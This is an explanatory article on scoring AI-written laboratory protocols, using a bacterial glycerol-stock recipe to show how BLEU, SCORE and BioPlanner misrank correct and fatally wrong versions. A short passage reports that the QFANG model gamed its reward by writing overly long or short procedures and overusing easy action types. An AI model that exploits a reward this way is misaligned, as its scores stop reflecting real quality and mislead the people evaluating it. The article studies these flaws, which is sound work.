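# Scoring the correctness of AI-generated laboratory protocols

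## What makes a laboratory protocol correct

A laboratory protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Scientists use protocols to repeat a procedure that someone else has worked out and get the same result. A protocol lists actions (add, mix, incubate, freeze) in order, with the materials, quantities and conditions, such as temperature and time, for each. Laboratories share protocols in journals, on suppliers' websites and in public collections. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) used one such collection, protocols.io, to test whether language models can plan experiments. The collection held over 9,000 public protocols at the time.

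A biologist can describe an experiment to a language model and get a fluent, plausible protocol within seconds, but someone then has to decide whether it is correct. "Correct" can mean that the protocol matches one a human wrote, that an expert finds it sound, that nothing is missing, that a robot or a novice could carry it out, or that the experiment works. A protocol can have some of these five properties without the others.

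Even a very small protocol shows most of the difficulty. To keep a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* for years, biologists store it as a glycerol stock, a tube of bacterial culture mixed with glycerol, which is a syrupy liquid that protects cell membranes during freezing. The six steps below follow the standard recipe in *Creating Bacterial Glycerol Stocks for Long-term Storage of Plasmids*, from Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA samples to laboratories. The overnight growth is written out in full.

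1. Inoculate 5 mL of LB broth, a common nutrient medium, with one *E. coli* colony.
2. Incubate at 37 °C for 16 h, shaking at 200 rpm.
3. Transfer 0.5 mL of the culture to a cryovial, a small screw-capped freezer tube.
4. Add 0.5 mL of 50% glycerol.
5. Mix.
6. Freeze at -80 °C.

In the reference protocol, the human-written version that a scorer takes as the right answer, the finished vial holds 1 mL at 25% glycerol.

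### Why judging a protocol is hard

Tiny details can decide the outcome of a protocol. O'Donoghue and colleagues give this as their first reason why evaluation is difficult, and add that metrics based on overlapping words can miss a change in the order of actions. Changing 37 °C to 73 °C in step 2 would kill the bacteria but leave almost all of the text the same. Other numbers in the same line, such as the shaking speed, hardly matter. Guyot, Pottier and colleagues (2013), in *Extremely rapid acclimation of Escherichia coli to high temperature*, shook their starter cultures at 200 rpm overnight. Sarnaik, Mhatre and colleagues (2021), in *Novel perspective on a conventional technique*, a study of frozen storage, used 250 rpm for 18 hours, and both groups got usable cultures. A scorer needs some microbiology to tell which number in step 2 would ruin the experiment if it were wrong.

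Level of detail is another problem, because the same procedure can be written in one line or twenty. Addgene compresses steps 1 and 2 into a single instruction to follow its separate page on overnight cultures. Guyot and colleagues use two sentences for these steps and include the size of the flask. Instructions for a student on their first day might run to a page, with a line each for labelling the tube, sterilising the loop and loosening the cap. None of these versions is wrong, but a program that compares them step by step will find few matches.

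There is no single right way to prepare a glycerol stock, so any reference protocol is partly an arbitrary choice. *Glycerol Stock Preparation*, from iGEM Thessaly, a team in the student synthetic-biology competition iGEM, puts the culture in the tube before the glycerol. Markelz Lab's *Preparing Glycerol Stocks* puts the glycerol in first, at 15% of the final volume, and dips the tube in liquid nitrogen before it goes into the freezer. Galloway Lab's *Glycerol Stocking* adds 2 mL of 60% glycerol to 4 mL of culture, for a final concentration of 20%, and then transfers the mixture to vials. According to Addgene, most laboratories store bacteria in 15–25% glycerol, and nobody knows the optimum.

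*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling et al., 2026), which presents a model trained to find faulty steps in protocols, concludes that disagreement with one reference cannot establish that a protocol is invalid where legitimate alternatives exist. Scientists often depart from references. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) builds 149 test questions from changes that working scientists had made to published protocols, and stresses that a good change must account for the steps downstream of it. A scorer therefore has to judge whether each difference from the reference is an error.

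### Three altered versions

Three small alterations to the glycerol protocol separate these cases.

The reordered version swaps steps 3 and 4, so the glycerol is in the vial before the culture is added. The vial ends up with the same contents either way, because step 5 mixes the two liquids. O'Donoghue and colleagues have direct evidence that this order works, since the glycerol-stock protocol that GPT-4 wrote for them used it and the bacteria grew after thawing. The mixing does matter, and Addgene advises shaking the tube five or six times until no layers remain. Swapping steps 5 and 6 would be a mistake, because the liquids can't be mixed once the tube is frozen.

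The wrong-temperature version has 73 °C in step 2, which kills the culture. Guyot and colleagues put two strains of *E. coli* into medium at a range of temperatures and counted the survivors. Both strains still grew at 45 °C. At 46 °C the counts fell, and after two hours at 53 °C no cells were left. When the researchers warmed the cultures slowly over several days, the bacteria acclimated somewhat, and one population survived at 52–54 °C. Even that best case is about 20 degrees below 73 °C. After 16 hours the broth would be clear, and steps 3 to 6, even if done correctly, would produce a frozen vial of dead cells.

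The missing-glycerol version leaves out step 4. Its outcome is less clear-cut, and the published measurements do not agree very well.

- Sleight, Wigginton and Lenski (2006), in *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli following long-term evolution*, froze *E. coli* at -80 °C with no protectant. Over 28 days with a single thaw they lost only 35% of the cells. Daily thawing was another matter: it killed about 34% each time, and after 28 cycles the count was down by roughly five orders of magnitude.
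- Ali, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Glacier Bacterium Produces High Yield of Cryoprotective Exopolysaccharide*, found no living cells after four unprotected cycles. With 20% glycerol they report 94% survival after seven. They worked that figure out from the logarithms of the counts, so the actual share of surviving cells was probably lower.
- Sarnaik and colleagues saw a significant loss of viability within 24 hours in cells frozen in their growth medium, and almost none in glycerol stocks. They measured this with a dye and did not count colonies.

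The set-up of Sarnaik and colleagues is closest to the example, since one of the other two groups froze its bacteria in a sparse glucose medium and the other in salt water. On balance, the missing-glycerol version probably gives a vial that works the first time and gets worse with every thaw. This fault also takes the longest to notice. Anyone who follows the wrong-temperature version sees clear broth the next morning and has lost a day. A vial without glycerol can sit in the freezer for a year before someone discovers the problem, and by then the original plate of bacteria, which keeps for a few weeks in the fridge, is no longer usable.

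### Five notions of correctness

*Agreement with a reference protocol* is the easiest notion to automate. The reordered version is a good protocol, but it doesn't fully agree with the reference. References can also contain mistakes. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written protocols into instrument commands. To test the system, the researchers had specialists review protocols published by iGEM teams, and the specialists corrected errors in 259 of them. A model that reproduced one of the uncorrected originals word for word would agree with it completely but still be wrong.

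A protocol has *scientific soundness in an expert's eyes* if a competent person reads it and thinks it would work. "Grow *E. coli* overnight, bring it to 25% glycerol, freeze at -80 °C" passes because an experienced microbiologist fills in the growth temperature, volumes and shaking without noticing. The protocol is still badly incomplete, since a newcomer would need those details to carry out even the first step.

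*Completeness* means that the protocol includes every necessary step, with the materials, quantities and conditions for each. The wrong-temperature version is complete because it gives every required number, even though the temperature would make the protocol fail. It would get full marks on a checklist that only covered whether step 2 includes a temperature, a duration and a speed.

A protocol is *executable* on a given instrument if the instrument accepts its commands, and by a person if they can follow the text without filling gaps. An executable protocol can still be unsound. In the device list that Li and colleagues publish, one heater-shaker accepts incubation temperatures from 25 to 105 °C, and one shaking incubator accepts 4 to 50 °C. The wrong-temperature version would pass the range check on the first machine and fail on the second, but neither limit is related to what *E. coli*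 can survive. Li and colleagues warn of "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment". A sound protocol can also be unexecutable. The Markelz Lab procedure involves lowering tubes into liquid nitrogen with tweezers, which a person can do easily but a pipetting robot cannot do.

*Success at the bench* is in many ways the notion of correctness people care about, but it depends on the measurement. Suppose someone makes a stock by the missing-glycerol version, thaws it the next day and spreads it on a plate. If the losses are similar to those Sleight and colleagues reported, two thirds of the cells are alive and the plate fills with bacteria. The protocol passes this test, but it is still a bad way to keep a strain for years. Good protocols can also fail at the bench, for instance when a technician picks a dead colony or the freezer breaks down. Written evaluations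 mostly don't measure bench success. Sivakumar and colleagues, for example, state that their benchmark does not directly measure whether models improve experimental outcomes.

### The errors a scorer has to catch

Knowing what faults look like helps a scorer under any notion of correctness. Li and colleagues introduced single errors into validated protocols and sorted the errors into four families. The table shows their examples beside faults of the same kind in the glycerol protocol.

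| Family | What goes wrong | Example from Li and colleagues | In the glycerol protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter or reagent | The action is right but a value or material is incompatible with it | Incubating at 4 °C in place of 37 °C | 73 °C in step 2 |
| Deleted critical step | A later step relies on something that never happened | No quenching (stopping the labelling reaction) before washing labelled cells | No glycerol |
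| Inconsistency between distant steps | Two steps look fine separately and contradict each other | Preparing *N* samples, then using reagents for *M* | Growing 5 mL of culture, then filling twenty vials with 0.5 mL each |
| Ambiguity | The text does not determine what to do | "An appropriate amount of buffer" in place of 500 µL of a named one | "Add some glycerol" |

The naturally occurring errors in the iGEM protocols fell into the same four families, although the specialists kept only cases with one clearly identifiable main defect, so more complicated failures may be under-represented. Shao and colleagues instead divide errors into those of action, object, parameter and state. A state error occurs when earlier steps have not established the conditions a step requires, and this category covers much of the second and third rows of the table. Their scheme has no obvious place for ambiguity.

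Some families of error are easier to spot than others. Li and colleagues gave several leading models protocols that each contained one planted error, and asked them to identify the type of error and repair it. Claude Opus 5 named the type correctly for 79% of the wrong parameters and 78% of the deleted steps, but for 54% of the inconsistencies and 47% of the ambiguities. Its repairs of deleted steps scored 39 out of 100, compared with 61 for wrong parameters. Presumably, noticing that a step is missing is easier than working out what it was.

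A scorer that grades steps one at a time can't find inconsistencies between them, because each step can be fine when read alone. Twenty vials is a reasonable number, and is wrong only because step 1 has just 5 mL of broth.

### One fatal error against many small ones

Each step of a protocol works on the product of the one before. In the wrong-temperature version, the last four steps are correct but useless because there is nothing alive to freeze. This kind of mistake is a fatal error, meaning that it makes the experiment fail even if everything else is right. Many mistakes are milder. For example, Addgene advises against snap-top tubes, which can pop open at -80 °C, and recommends labeling both the lid and the tube. A protocol without either precaution is worse, but it will usually give a usable stock.

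Averaging over steps can rank an incorrect protocol above a correct one. Five of the six steps in the wrong-temperature version are identical to the reference, so a scorer that counts exact matches gives it 83%. Another version combines settings that other laboratories use: 4 mL of broth, 18 hours at 250 rpm, 0.8 mL of culture, 0.4 mL of 60% glycerol, then mix and freeze. The vial ends up at 20% glycerol, well within the usual range, and the bacteria should be fine. But only the last two steps match the reference exactly, so this version scores 33%.

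At the same per-step accuracy, a longer protocol is more likely to contain a fatal error. If a model avoids fatal errors in 95% of the steps it writes, and its mistakes are independent (a simplification, since real mistakes probably cluster), a six-step protocol has a 74% chance of being free of fatal errors. At 12.5 steps, the average length in O'Donoghue and colleagues' dataset, that chance falls to about 53%. A model with a high per-step score could therefore still make a fatal error in nearly half of its protocols.

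A grader can judge a whole protocol separately from its individual steps. Shao and colleagues do this, and they label the entire protocol wrong if it contains one substantive error. A grader can also give more weight to the decisive points, as Sivakumar and colleagues do in their scoring criteria.

Many scorers report precision and recall instead of a single average. Precision is the share of the model's steps that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference steps that the model included. The missing-glycerol version has five steps, all of them in the reference, so its precision is 100%. It covers five of the six reference steps, so its recall is 83%. A version with all six steps plus a pointless seventh would have 100% recall and 86% precision. The reordered version scores 100% on both because neither measure depends on order. The wrong-temperature version also scores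 100% on both if the scorer compares only the names of the actions and not details such as temperature.

Precision and recall also describe how well a checker finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags. Recall is the more important of the two here because wrong steps are rare, so a checker can miss most of them and still classify most steps correctly. In a test by Shao and colleagues, roughly one step in nine was wrong, judging from their published error rates. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, classified 86% of the steps correctly but caught only 11% of the wrong ones. A checker that approved every step would have classified about 88% correctly. The model that Shao and colleagues trained for the task classified 95% correctly but still missed three in ten of the wrong steps.

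## Comparing steps with a reference protocol

The most direct way to score a generated protocol is to measure how much it shares with a reference protocol. A program can do this for thousands of protocols in minutes without a biologist. Some programs count shared words. Others split both protocols into steps and match the steps of one to those of the other, a method known as step alignment.

### Counting shared words

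The oldest measures come from machine translation and text summarisation, and they treat a protocol as a string of words or characters.

- BLEU takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the generated text and works out what share of them also occur in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction if the generated text is shorter than the reference.
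- ROUGE works in the other direction and measures how much of the reference turns up in the generated text.
- METEOR also matches words, but accepts synonyms and different endings of the same word.
- Levenshtein similarity depends on how many single-character changes turn one text into the other.
- BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its meaning in context, and then compares the lists.

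Changing 37 to 73 alters one of the glycerol protocol's 42 words, not counting step numbers. The shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words are then 97.6%, 95.1%, 92.5% and 89.7%, which gives a BLEU-4 of about 94 out of 100. Levenshtein similarity is about 99%. BLEU gives every word the same weight, so it deducts exactly as much for writing "add" instead of "transfer" in step 3, which makes no difference at the bench. The reordered version scores 88 because swapping two steps breaks up the word runs at three places where steps meet. BLEU therefore ranks the version with 73, which kills the bacteria, above the reordered version, which works.

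Embeddings may not distinguish 37 from 73, since both are two-digit numbers in the same position in the same sentence. BERTScore values also tend to be nearly the same for everything. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of a protocol-writing model under slightly different scoring rules. The share of answers with the right number of steps ranged from 32% to 53%, while BERTScore stayed between 97.6 and 97.8.

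### How well copying scores

A test from chemistry helps show how to interpret a respectable overlap score. In *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe QFANG, a model that writes procedures for chemical reactions. They collected 905,990 reactions, mostly from patents, and had GPT-4o rewrite each procedure as a sequence of actions from a fixed list of 24. They used the most recent tenth of the reactions as the test set.

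For each test reaction, one method in the comparison looks up the most similar reaction in the training data and returns that reaction's procedure unchanged.

| Method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Order of actions | Share of answers at least 90% identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the most similar reaction | 39.1 | 50.0 | 65.1 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 31.8 | 57.4 | 8.4 | 0.0% |
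| GPT-5 with three examples | 54.4 | 66.9 | 61.1 | 0.6% |
| QFANG | 61.3 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 0.3% |

Copying scores higher than GPT-5 on the order of actions, even though GPT-5's prompt included the copied text among its three examples, which were the three most similar reactions with their procedures. Liu and colleagues suggest that many test reactions have close analogues in the training data. It probably also matters that patent procedures follow a routine (dissolve, add, stir, extract, concentrate), so a method can score well on order by reproducing it. But the copied procedure gives the reagents and quantities for a different molecule, so its score of 65.1 is not evidence that a chemist could use it to make the right one.

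The choice of measure also changes the ranking. GPT-4o beats copying on METEOR by 7 points and loses to it on order by 57.

Liu and colleagues are themselves sceptical of these measures. Replacing sodium hydride (NaH) with sodium hydroxide (NaOH) adds one letter and incurs a very small penalty, but the two are different reagents and confusing them can be dangerous. Writing NEt₃ for triethylamine incurs a larger penalty, although both names refer to the same substance. Liu and colleagues therefore also built a grader based on a language model.

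### SCORE, a measure built on steps

Sun and colleagues tried to fix the problem by comparing the structure of protocols instead of their wording. They used their measure, SCORE, to train and evaluate a model named Thoth.

SCORE only works on answers in a fixed form. The model has to write out its reasoning, then a structured list of steps, then the same steps in plain English, then a safety note. Each entry in the structured list has one action, the objects it applies to, and its parameters. Step 2 of the glycerol protocol would have the action "incubate", the object "culture", and the parameters "37 °C", "16 h" and "200 rpm". The overall formula is a product of four terms:

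SCORE = format gate × consistency gate × step scale × step semantics

Each of the two gates scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An answer passes the format gate if all four parts are present in the right order and a program can read the structured list. It passes the consistency gate if the structured list and the plain-English version have the same number of steps, and at least 95% of the terms in each structured step also appear in its plain-English counterpart. Neither gate compares the answer with the reference. The wrong-temperature version passes both gates because it gives 73 °C in both the structured list and the plain-English version.

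*Step scale* compares the number of steps with the number in the reference. If *d* is the difference, then

step scale = cos(π*d* / 2*M*) if *d* is less than *M*, and 0 otherwise

where *M* is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down, and at least 1. For a six-step reference *M* is 3. An answer that is one step off gets 0.87, two steps off gets 0.5, and three or more gets nothing. There is a further deduction if the steps average more than 30 words.

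*Step semantics* is the most complicated term:

step semantics = order + average over matched pairs of *m* × (object overlap + ½ × parameter overlap)

The order part is 1 if the sequence of actions is identical to the reference, or if deleting steps from one sequence gives the other. Otherwise it is 0, for example when two steps are swapped.

To find the matched pairs, the program goes through the generated actions in order and pairs each with the next unused action of the same name in the reference. It never goes backwards, so an action whose counterpart comes before the last match is left unpaired. For each pair, object overlap is the number of shared objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both lists, with some credit for related names. The program calculates parameter overlap the same way, but counts it only if the object overlap is at least 0.5, because a temperature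 is meaningless if it applies to the wrong object.

The factor *m* reduces the credit for steps that are out of position. If a step is at position *i* in the answer and *j* in a reference of *D* steps,

*m* = 1 − (|*i* − *j*| / *D*)^1.5

In a six-step protocol, a step one position away from its correct place keeps 93% of its credit. A perfect answer scores 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 + 1 + ½) = 2.5.

### The glycerol protocol under SCORE

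The table gives results for the three altered versions and for two other protocols, both of which work. One is the earlier version with settings from other laboratories. The other differs from the reference only in step 3, which uses "add" instead of "transfer". The calculation treats each setting, such as "37 °C", as a single unit.

| Version | Does it work? | BLEU-4 | SCORE (maximum 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
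| Wrong temperature | No | 94 | 2.46 |
| Borrowed settings | Yes | 64 | 2.24 |
| Missing glycerol | At first, then worse with each thaw | 81 | 2.13 |
| Reordered | Yes | 88 | 1.48 |
| "Add" for "transfer" | Yes | 94 | 1.20 |

The only version that is certain to fail comes top, and the two at the bottom are both correct.

The wrong-temperature version has the right actions in the right order on the right objects, so it loses credit only on the parameters of step 2. Two of the three settings agree, and the two lists together contain four different settings, so the overlap is 2/4. Parameters have half weight, and the program averages over six steps, so the deduction is 0.5 × 0.5 / 6, or about 0.04. Getting every setting in that step wrong would lower the score by only 0.08. The temperature error might not lower the score at all, because SCORE breaks parameters into word fragments and compares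 them as unordered sets. If the program splits numbers into digits, as some do, 37 and 73 both become the set {3, 7}.

Sun and colleagues chose this leniency deliberately, reasoning that researchers may accept small errors of detail if the experimental logic holds. That reasoning is right for the shaking speed but wrong for the temperature, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

The version without glycerol keeps its full mark for order because its remaining steps are in the same order as in the reference. The average covers only matched pairs, so the missing step doesn't lower it directly. Mixing and freezing each come one place early and lose 7%. Almost all of the deduction comes from the step-count penalty, which multiplies the total by 0.87. The deduction would be much the same for any missing step. For example, a protocol without the mixing step would score 2.15.

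In the reordered version, the order part of the score drops to 0, which lowers the score by a full point. The program matches "add" with the fourth reference step, so "transfer" is left unmatched because its counterpart is the third step. The remaining pairs average 1.48.

The last row may be the most troubling, because the protocol loses more than half of the marks over one changed verb, which every biologist would ignore. The order part is again 0. The program also pairs "add the culture" with "add the glycerol" in the reference, finds no objects in common, and has nothing left to pair with the real glycerol step.

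The order term depends only on verbs. If the reference used "add" for both liquids, the reordered version would get the full mark for order and 2.0 overall. Pouring water into concentrated acid is dangerous and pouring acid into water is standard practice, but both procedures consist of "add" followed by "add". The object overlap would capture the difference only as a partial mismatch.

### Worse protocols or longer ones

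Sun and colleagues built a test called SciRecipe-Eval from 400 published protocols. Half of its roughly 600 questions ask the model to summarise a procedure or break part of it into steps. The other half are practical problems: finding a parameter, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, working without a piece of equipment, changing the scale, and working safely. The model gets a list of the actions it may use, which reduces the trouble with synonyms but helps less when two verbs on the list fit the same step, such as "add" and "transfer". For answers of four or more actions, the list also includes one to four actions that don't belong.

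The headline figure is an average of nine measures. Four count overlapping words or keywords, and five come from the components of SCORE:

- whether the number of steps is exactly right;
- whether the sequence of actions is exactly right;
- how much of the sequence the answer preserves;
- how well the objects and parameters of matched steps agree;
- a rank correlation between the positions of matched steps.

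The fifth, a correlation, does not distinguish between answers that have at least two matches. The matching procedure accepts only pairs that are already in order, so by the printed definition the correlation is always 1 for these answers.

Thoth averages 52.1, GPT-4o 48.4 and GPT-5 32.8. Qwen3-8B, the small open model from which Thoth was trained, averages 34.3. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 writes worse protocols than a model that can run on a single graphics card, even though it scores lower.

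Length is the more likely explanation. GPT-5's answers had the same number of steps as the reference 19% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. The reference answers are short by design. The instructions for writing the training questions, which the test questions resemble, required two to six steps per answer. If the reference has four steps, SCORE gives zero to any answer with six or more.

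Getting the length of answers wrong can lower the average score on this test by over 20 points, even when the matched steps are about as good as before. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Sun and colleagues did for another purpose, in which they trained a version of Thoth without the terms that control step count and step length. Its answers became either too long or incomplete. The agreement of objects and parameters barely changed (45.4 compared with 46.6), but the overall average fell from 52.1 to 30.4, which is below GPT-5's.

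GPT-5 also seems to understand protocols better than GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues tested both on BioProBench, a 2025 benchmark of questions about biological protocols. GPT-5 answered 71% of the general questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 61%. GPT-5 put shuffled steps back in exactly the right order 49% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

Length may be only part of the explanation, though. GPT-5 scored 27.8 on the agreement of objects and parameters, while GPT-4o scored 40.0. Extra steps lower this score by pushing later steps out of position, but probably not enough to account for the whole difference. GPT-5 may also have picked different materials, or some of its answers may have broken the required format. Sun and colleagues don't report how long GPT-5's answers were.

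Sun and colleagues print some long answers by other models. One question asks for the exact steps for "fixing and staining" clusters of cells in a named published protocol. The reference has four steps: wash, remove the liquid, incubate in a fixative, and wash again. Grok 4 gave 13 steps and OpenAI's o1 gave 19, both including antibody staining. Sun and colleagues present these answers as overthinking, but the question asks about staining and the reference has no staining step. A biologist who had only the question might well prefer the longer answers. The question also partly tests memory, since it asks for the steps used in one particular paper.

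GPT-5 Chat, a sibling of GPT-5, wrote the training answers from the published protocols, and the test set came from a similar process. If GPT-5 Chat also wrote the test answers, they are a model's condensed version of a human protocol. Yet GPT-5 Chat scores only 42.5 on the test. It had the source protocol when it wrote the training answers, which would explain some of the shortfall. The rest may just reflect how many reasonable answers each question has.

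The results by question type fit this reading. Every model did better on scaling a recipe than on troubleshooting. Thoth scored 71.0 on scaling and 46.9 on troubleshooting, and GPT-5 scored 51.8 and 17.6. There is only one right set of volumes for scaling a 500 mL recipe down to 100 mL, but there are many things to try when a needle keeps clogging, and the reference contains one of them. Troubleshooting may also be harder, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

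### Training on the measure

Thoth was trained first on a large number of protocols, then to imitate the structured answers in the training set, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. That program was SCORE, so Thoth leads a ranking in which five of the nine measures are parts of its training target. The test questions also come from much the same process as its training questions.

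The last training stage raised the SCORE-based measures by about 11 points on average and the word-overlap measures by about 4. The word-overlap gain is some evidence of real improvement, since word overlap wasn't part of the reward. But a model can improve on the rewarded measure while getting worse on another. When Sun and colleagues used word overlap as the reward, BLEU rose from 43.6 to 45.5, while the share of answers with the right number of steps fell from 53% to 44.5%.

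Sun and colleagues report no comparison of SCORE with biologists' judgement, which would be needed to know whether a higher SCORE means a better protocol. Three doctoral students reviewed samples of the questions and reference answers, which checked the data but not the scoring. The paper calls the five SCORE-based measures "executability metrics", although nobody carried out the protocols.

One published example concerns how to make a cloudy suspension of gut bacteria for a faecal transplant clearer without losing living microbes. Thoth's written reasoning recommends a 0.2 µm filter, which laboratories use to sterilise liquids because bacteria can't get through it. The filtered liquid would be clear but useless for the transplant. If the reference answer also involved filtering, Thoth would get credit for the action, and the pore size would count as one parameter among several.

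The reward that Liu and colleagues used to train QFANG is stricter. It compares each action with the one at the same position in the reference. An action in an invalid format gets −1. An action of the wrong type gets 0, regardless of its details. An action of the right type gets 1, plus up to 1 for its necessary parameters and up to 1 for its optional ones. Synonymous actions count as wrong, an assumption that Liu and colleagues acknowledge making to keep the checking simple.

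The maximum reward for the glycerol protocol would be 18. The reordered version gets 12 because two of its six actions are in the wrong place. The missing-glycerol version gets only 9 because every action after the missing step is compared with the wrong reference action. The wrong-temperature version would get about 17.5, if temperature and time are the necessary parameters of incubation and shaking speed is optional. Separating necessary from optional parameters is a real improvement on SCORE, but the fatal temperature error still lowers the reward by only about 0.5.

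Liu and colleagues also had to stop the model from exploiting the reward. With a fixed penalty for extra actions, the model began to write procedures that were too long or too short, depending on the size of the penalty. They replaced the fixed penalty with one that adjusts to the other answers in the same batch. They added another correction because some types of action are easier to get right than others, and the model could learn to overuse the easier ones.

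The case for such measures is mostly practical. In the settings that Sun and colleagues list, the last stage of training used about 10,000 questions, with five attempts at each and 15 passes through the data, or roughly 750,000 answers to score. No panel of biologists could score that many, and the researchers considered a language model too expensive to use as a grader. A formula also gives the same protocol the same score every time, and anyone can trace a lost mark to a particular step. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether this week's version of a model is better than last week's.

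Averaging over many questions also helps. If two models depart from the references in equally harmless ways, the unfair deductions roughly cancel out and the comparison between them is sound. But if one model has a consistent style, such as writing out more steps, it can lose points unfairly again and again, and adding more questions won't correct this.

### Several valid protocols and one reference

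A scorer can avoid relying on a single reference by comparing the answer with several and keeping the best score. With a second reference that adds the glycerol first, as Markelz Lab does, the reordered version would score the full 2.5.

Adding references has two limits. A protocol with ten independent choices between two acceptable options has 1,024 correct versions, and nobody will write them all out. Extra references also can't remove undeserved credit, because the best-match score can only stay the same or go up, so the wrong-temperature version still gets 2.46.

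Sun and colleagues describe a looser rule, in which the order term is the length of the longest sequence of actions common to both protocols, divided by the length of the reference. The reordered version keeps five of six actions in order, so its order term rises from 0 to 0.83 and its total from 1.48 to 2.31. But swapping the last two steps, so that the vial is frozen before it is mixed, also gives 2.31. Both versions score 1.48 under the strict rule, so neither rule distinguishes the harmless swap from the harmful one.

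Sun and colleagues' own example has the same problem. The reference steps are harvest, lyse (break the cells open), centrifuge and quantify. An answer that puts centrifuging before lysing scores 0.75 under the looser rule, although the order of those two steps usually matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues prefer the strict rule for this reason. It also worked better in training, and models trained with it did better even on the looser measure of order.

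It would be more exact to record which steps depend on which. For the glycerol protocol, the list would require adding both liquids before mixing, and mixing before freezing. A scorer with that list would accept the reordered version and reject the frozen, unmixed one. However, someone with the relevant expertise has to write the list for every reference, and the method was attractive because it took little effort. To catch the 73 °C error, the scorer would also need a range of safe values for each important setting.

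Some researchers have abandoned the single answer key. The benchmark from Sivakumar and colleagues scores free-form answers with weighted rubrics, which specify what a correct answer must address but not how to word it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from requests that scientists sent to an AI agent, also gives up a clean reference key, which it describes as a trade for fidelity to real scientific work.

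## Matching pseudocode functions

A generated protocol is easier to mark against a reference if the model has to build it from a fixed set of parts. O'Donoghue and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with BioPlanner. Their program compares protocols written as pseudocode, which looks like computer code but is meant for people to read. Each line calls a pseudofunction, a named laboratory action with its settings (its arguments) in brackets. The glycerol protocol could look like this:

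```
Inoculate(medium="LB broth", volume="5 mL", source="one E. coli colony")
Incubate(temperature="37 °C", time="16 h", shaking="200 rpm")
Transfer(material="culture", volume="0.5 mL", to="cryovial")
Add(material="50% glycerol", volume="0.5 mL", to="cryovial")
Mix(container="cryovial")
Freeze(container="cryovial", temperature="-80 °C")
```

BioPlanner uses language models in two roles. The "teacher", GPT-4, reads the whole protocol, defines the functions needed to express it and writes the pseudocode. The "student", the model under test, gets only the title, a short description and the teacher's list of functions, and writes its own pseudocode from those. A program then compares the two versions.

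This makes each line close to a multiple-choice question. The average protocol in the dataset has about ten functions, so a blind guess at one line is right about one time in ten, and a program can check the answer exactly. The student can't lose marks for writing "add" where the reference has "transfer" if only one of them is on the list. The list also fixes the level of detail. With the six functions above, a model can't write separate lines for labelling the tube and loosening the cap, so it is less likely to lose marks for thoroughness, as GPT-5 probably did under SCORE. The student still has to choose the order of the lines and the values of the arguments.

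### The BioProt dataset

O'Donoghue and colleagues built the BioProt dataset from 100 protocols on protocols.io. They left out protocols with no description, with fewer than three steps, or with tables, images or linked files that a text-only model could not read. They also left out any too badly written for a person to replicate.

The teacher model worked from one example. If its code was not valid Python, a function had no arguments, or a number had no unit, it received an automatic error message and had to try again. A laboratory scientist then checked every protocol and its pseudocode line by line. Of the 100 protocols, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed edits to one to three lines, and 17 needed more.

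The most common error was a missing unit, despite the automatic check, and a competent scientist could usually work around it. The more serious errors were missing details in long technical steps and materials, such as buffers, whose composition the pseudocode did not explain. The 41 edited protocols had an average of 11.8 edited lines, or about 480 in total. The 24 lightly edited protocols account for at most 72 of these, so the other 17 protocols had an average of at least 24 edited lines each. The average protocol has only 17 lines of pseudocode. GPT-4's pseudocode seems to have been either nearly right or, for some of the longer protocols, in need of a rewrite.

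### How the scores work

BioPlanner has one test for single steps and another for whole protocols.

- *Next-step accuracy.* The student sees the correct pseudocode up to some point and names the next function. The score is the number of correct names divided by *N*, the number of steps.
- *Precision and recall of functions.* The student writes the whole protocol, and the program calculates both measures over its function calls. Repeats count, so an answer that mixes once when the reference mixes twice has missed a call.
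- *Normalised edit distance.* This is *L* / *N*, where *L* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the student's sequence of functions into the reference sequence, and *N* is the length of the reference. Lower is better. A perfect answer scores 0, a blank one scores 1, and a very long one can score more than 1.
- *Argument scores.* Precision and recall show whether the student used the right argument names. For the values, the program uses BLEU and SciBERTScore, which is the average cosine similarity between embeddings from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers.

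The program scores arguments only where the function is right, so that it doesn't penalize a model twice for one wrong function. This is reasonable, but the program may then score two models on different arguments. For example, if a model gets only the simple functions right, the program scores it only on simple arguments.

### Right functions in the wrong order

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later a small open model, Llama-2 7B. All three are now old, and the pattern in their scores is more useful than the scores themselves. The table shows results for runs in which the student received no error messages. "Shuffled" means the student got the function list in random order.

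| Model | Function list | Next-step accuracy | Precision | Recall | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Teacher's order | 71% | 92% | 91% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | Shuffled | 57% | 93% | 88% | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | Teacher's order | 65% | 93% | 90% | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | Shuffled | 36% | 92% | 86% | 0.95 |
| Llama-2 7B | Shuffled | Could not do the task | 82% | 45% | 0.63 |

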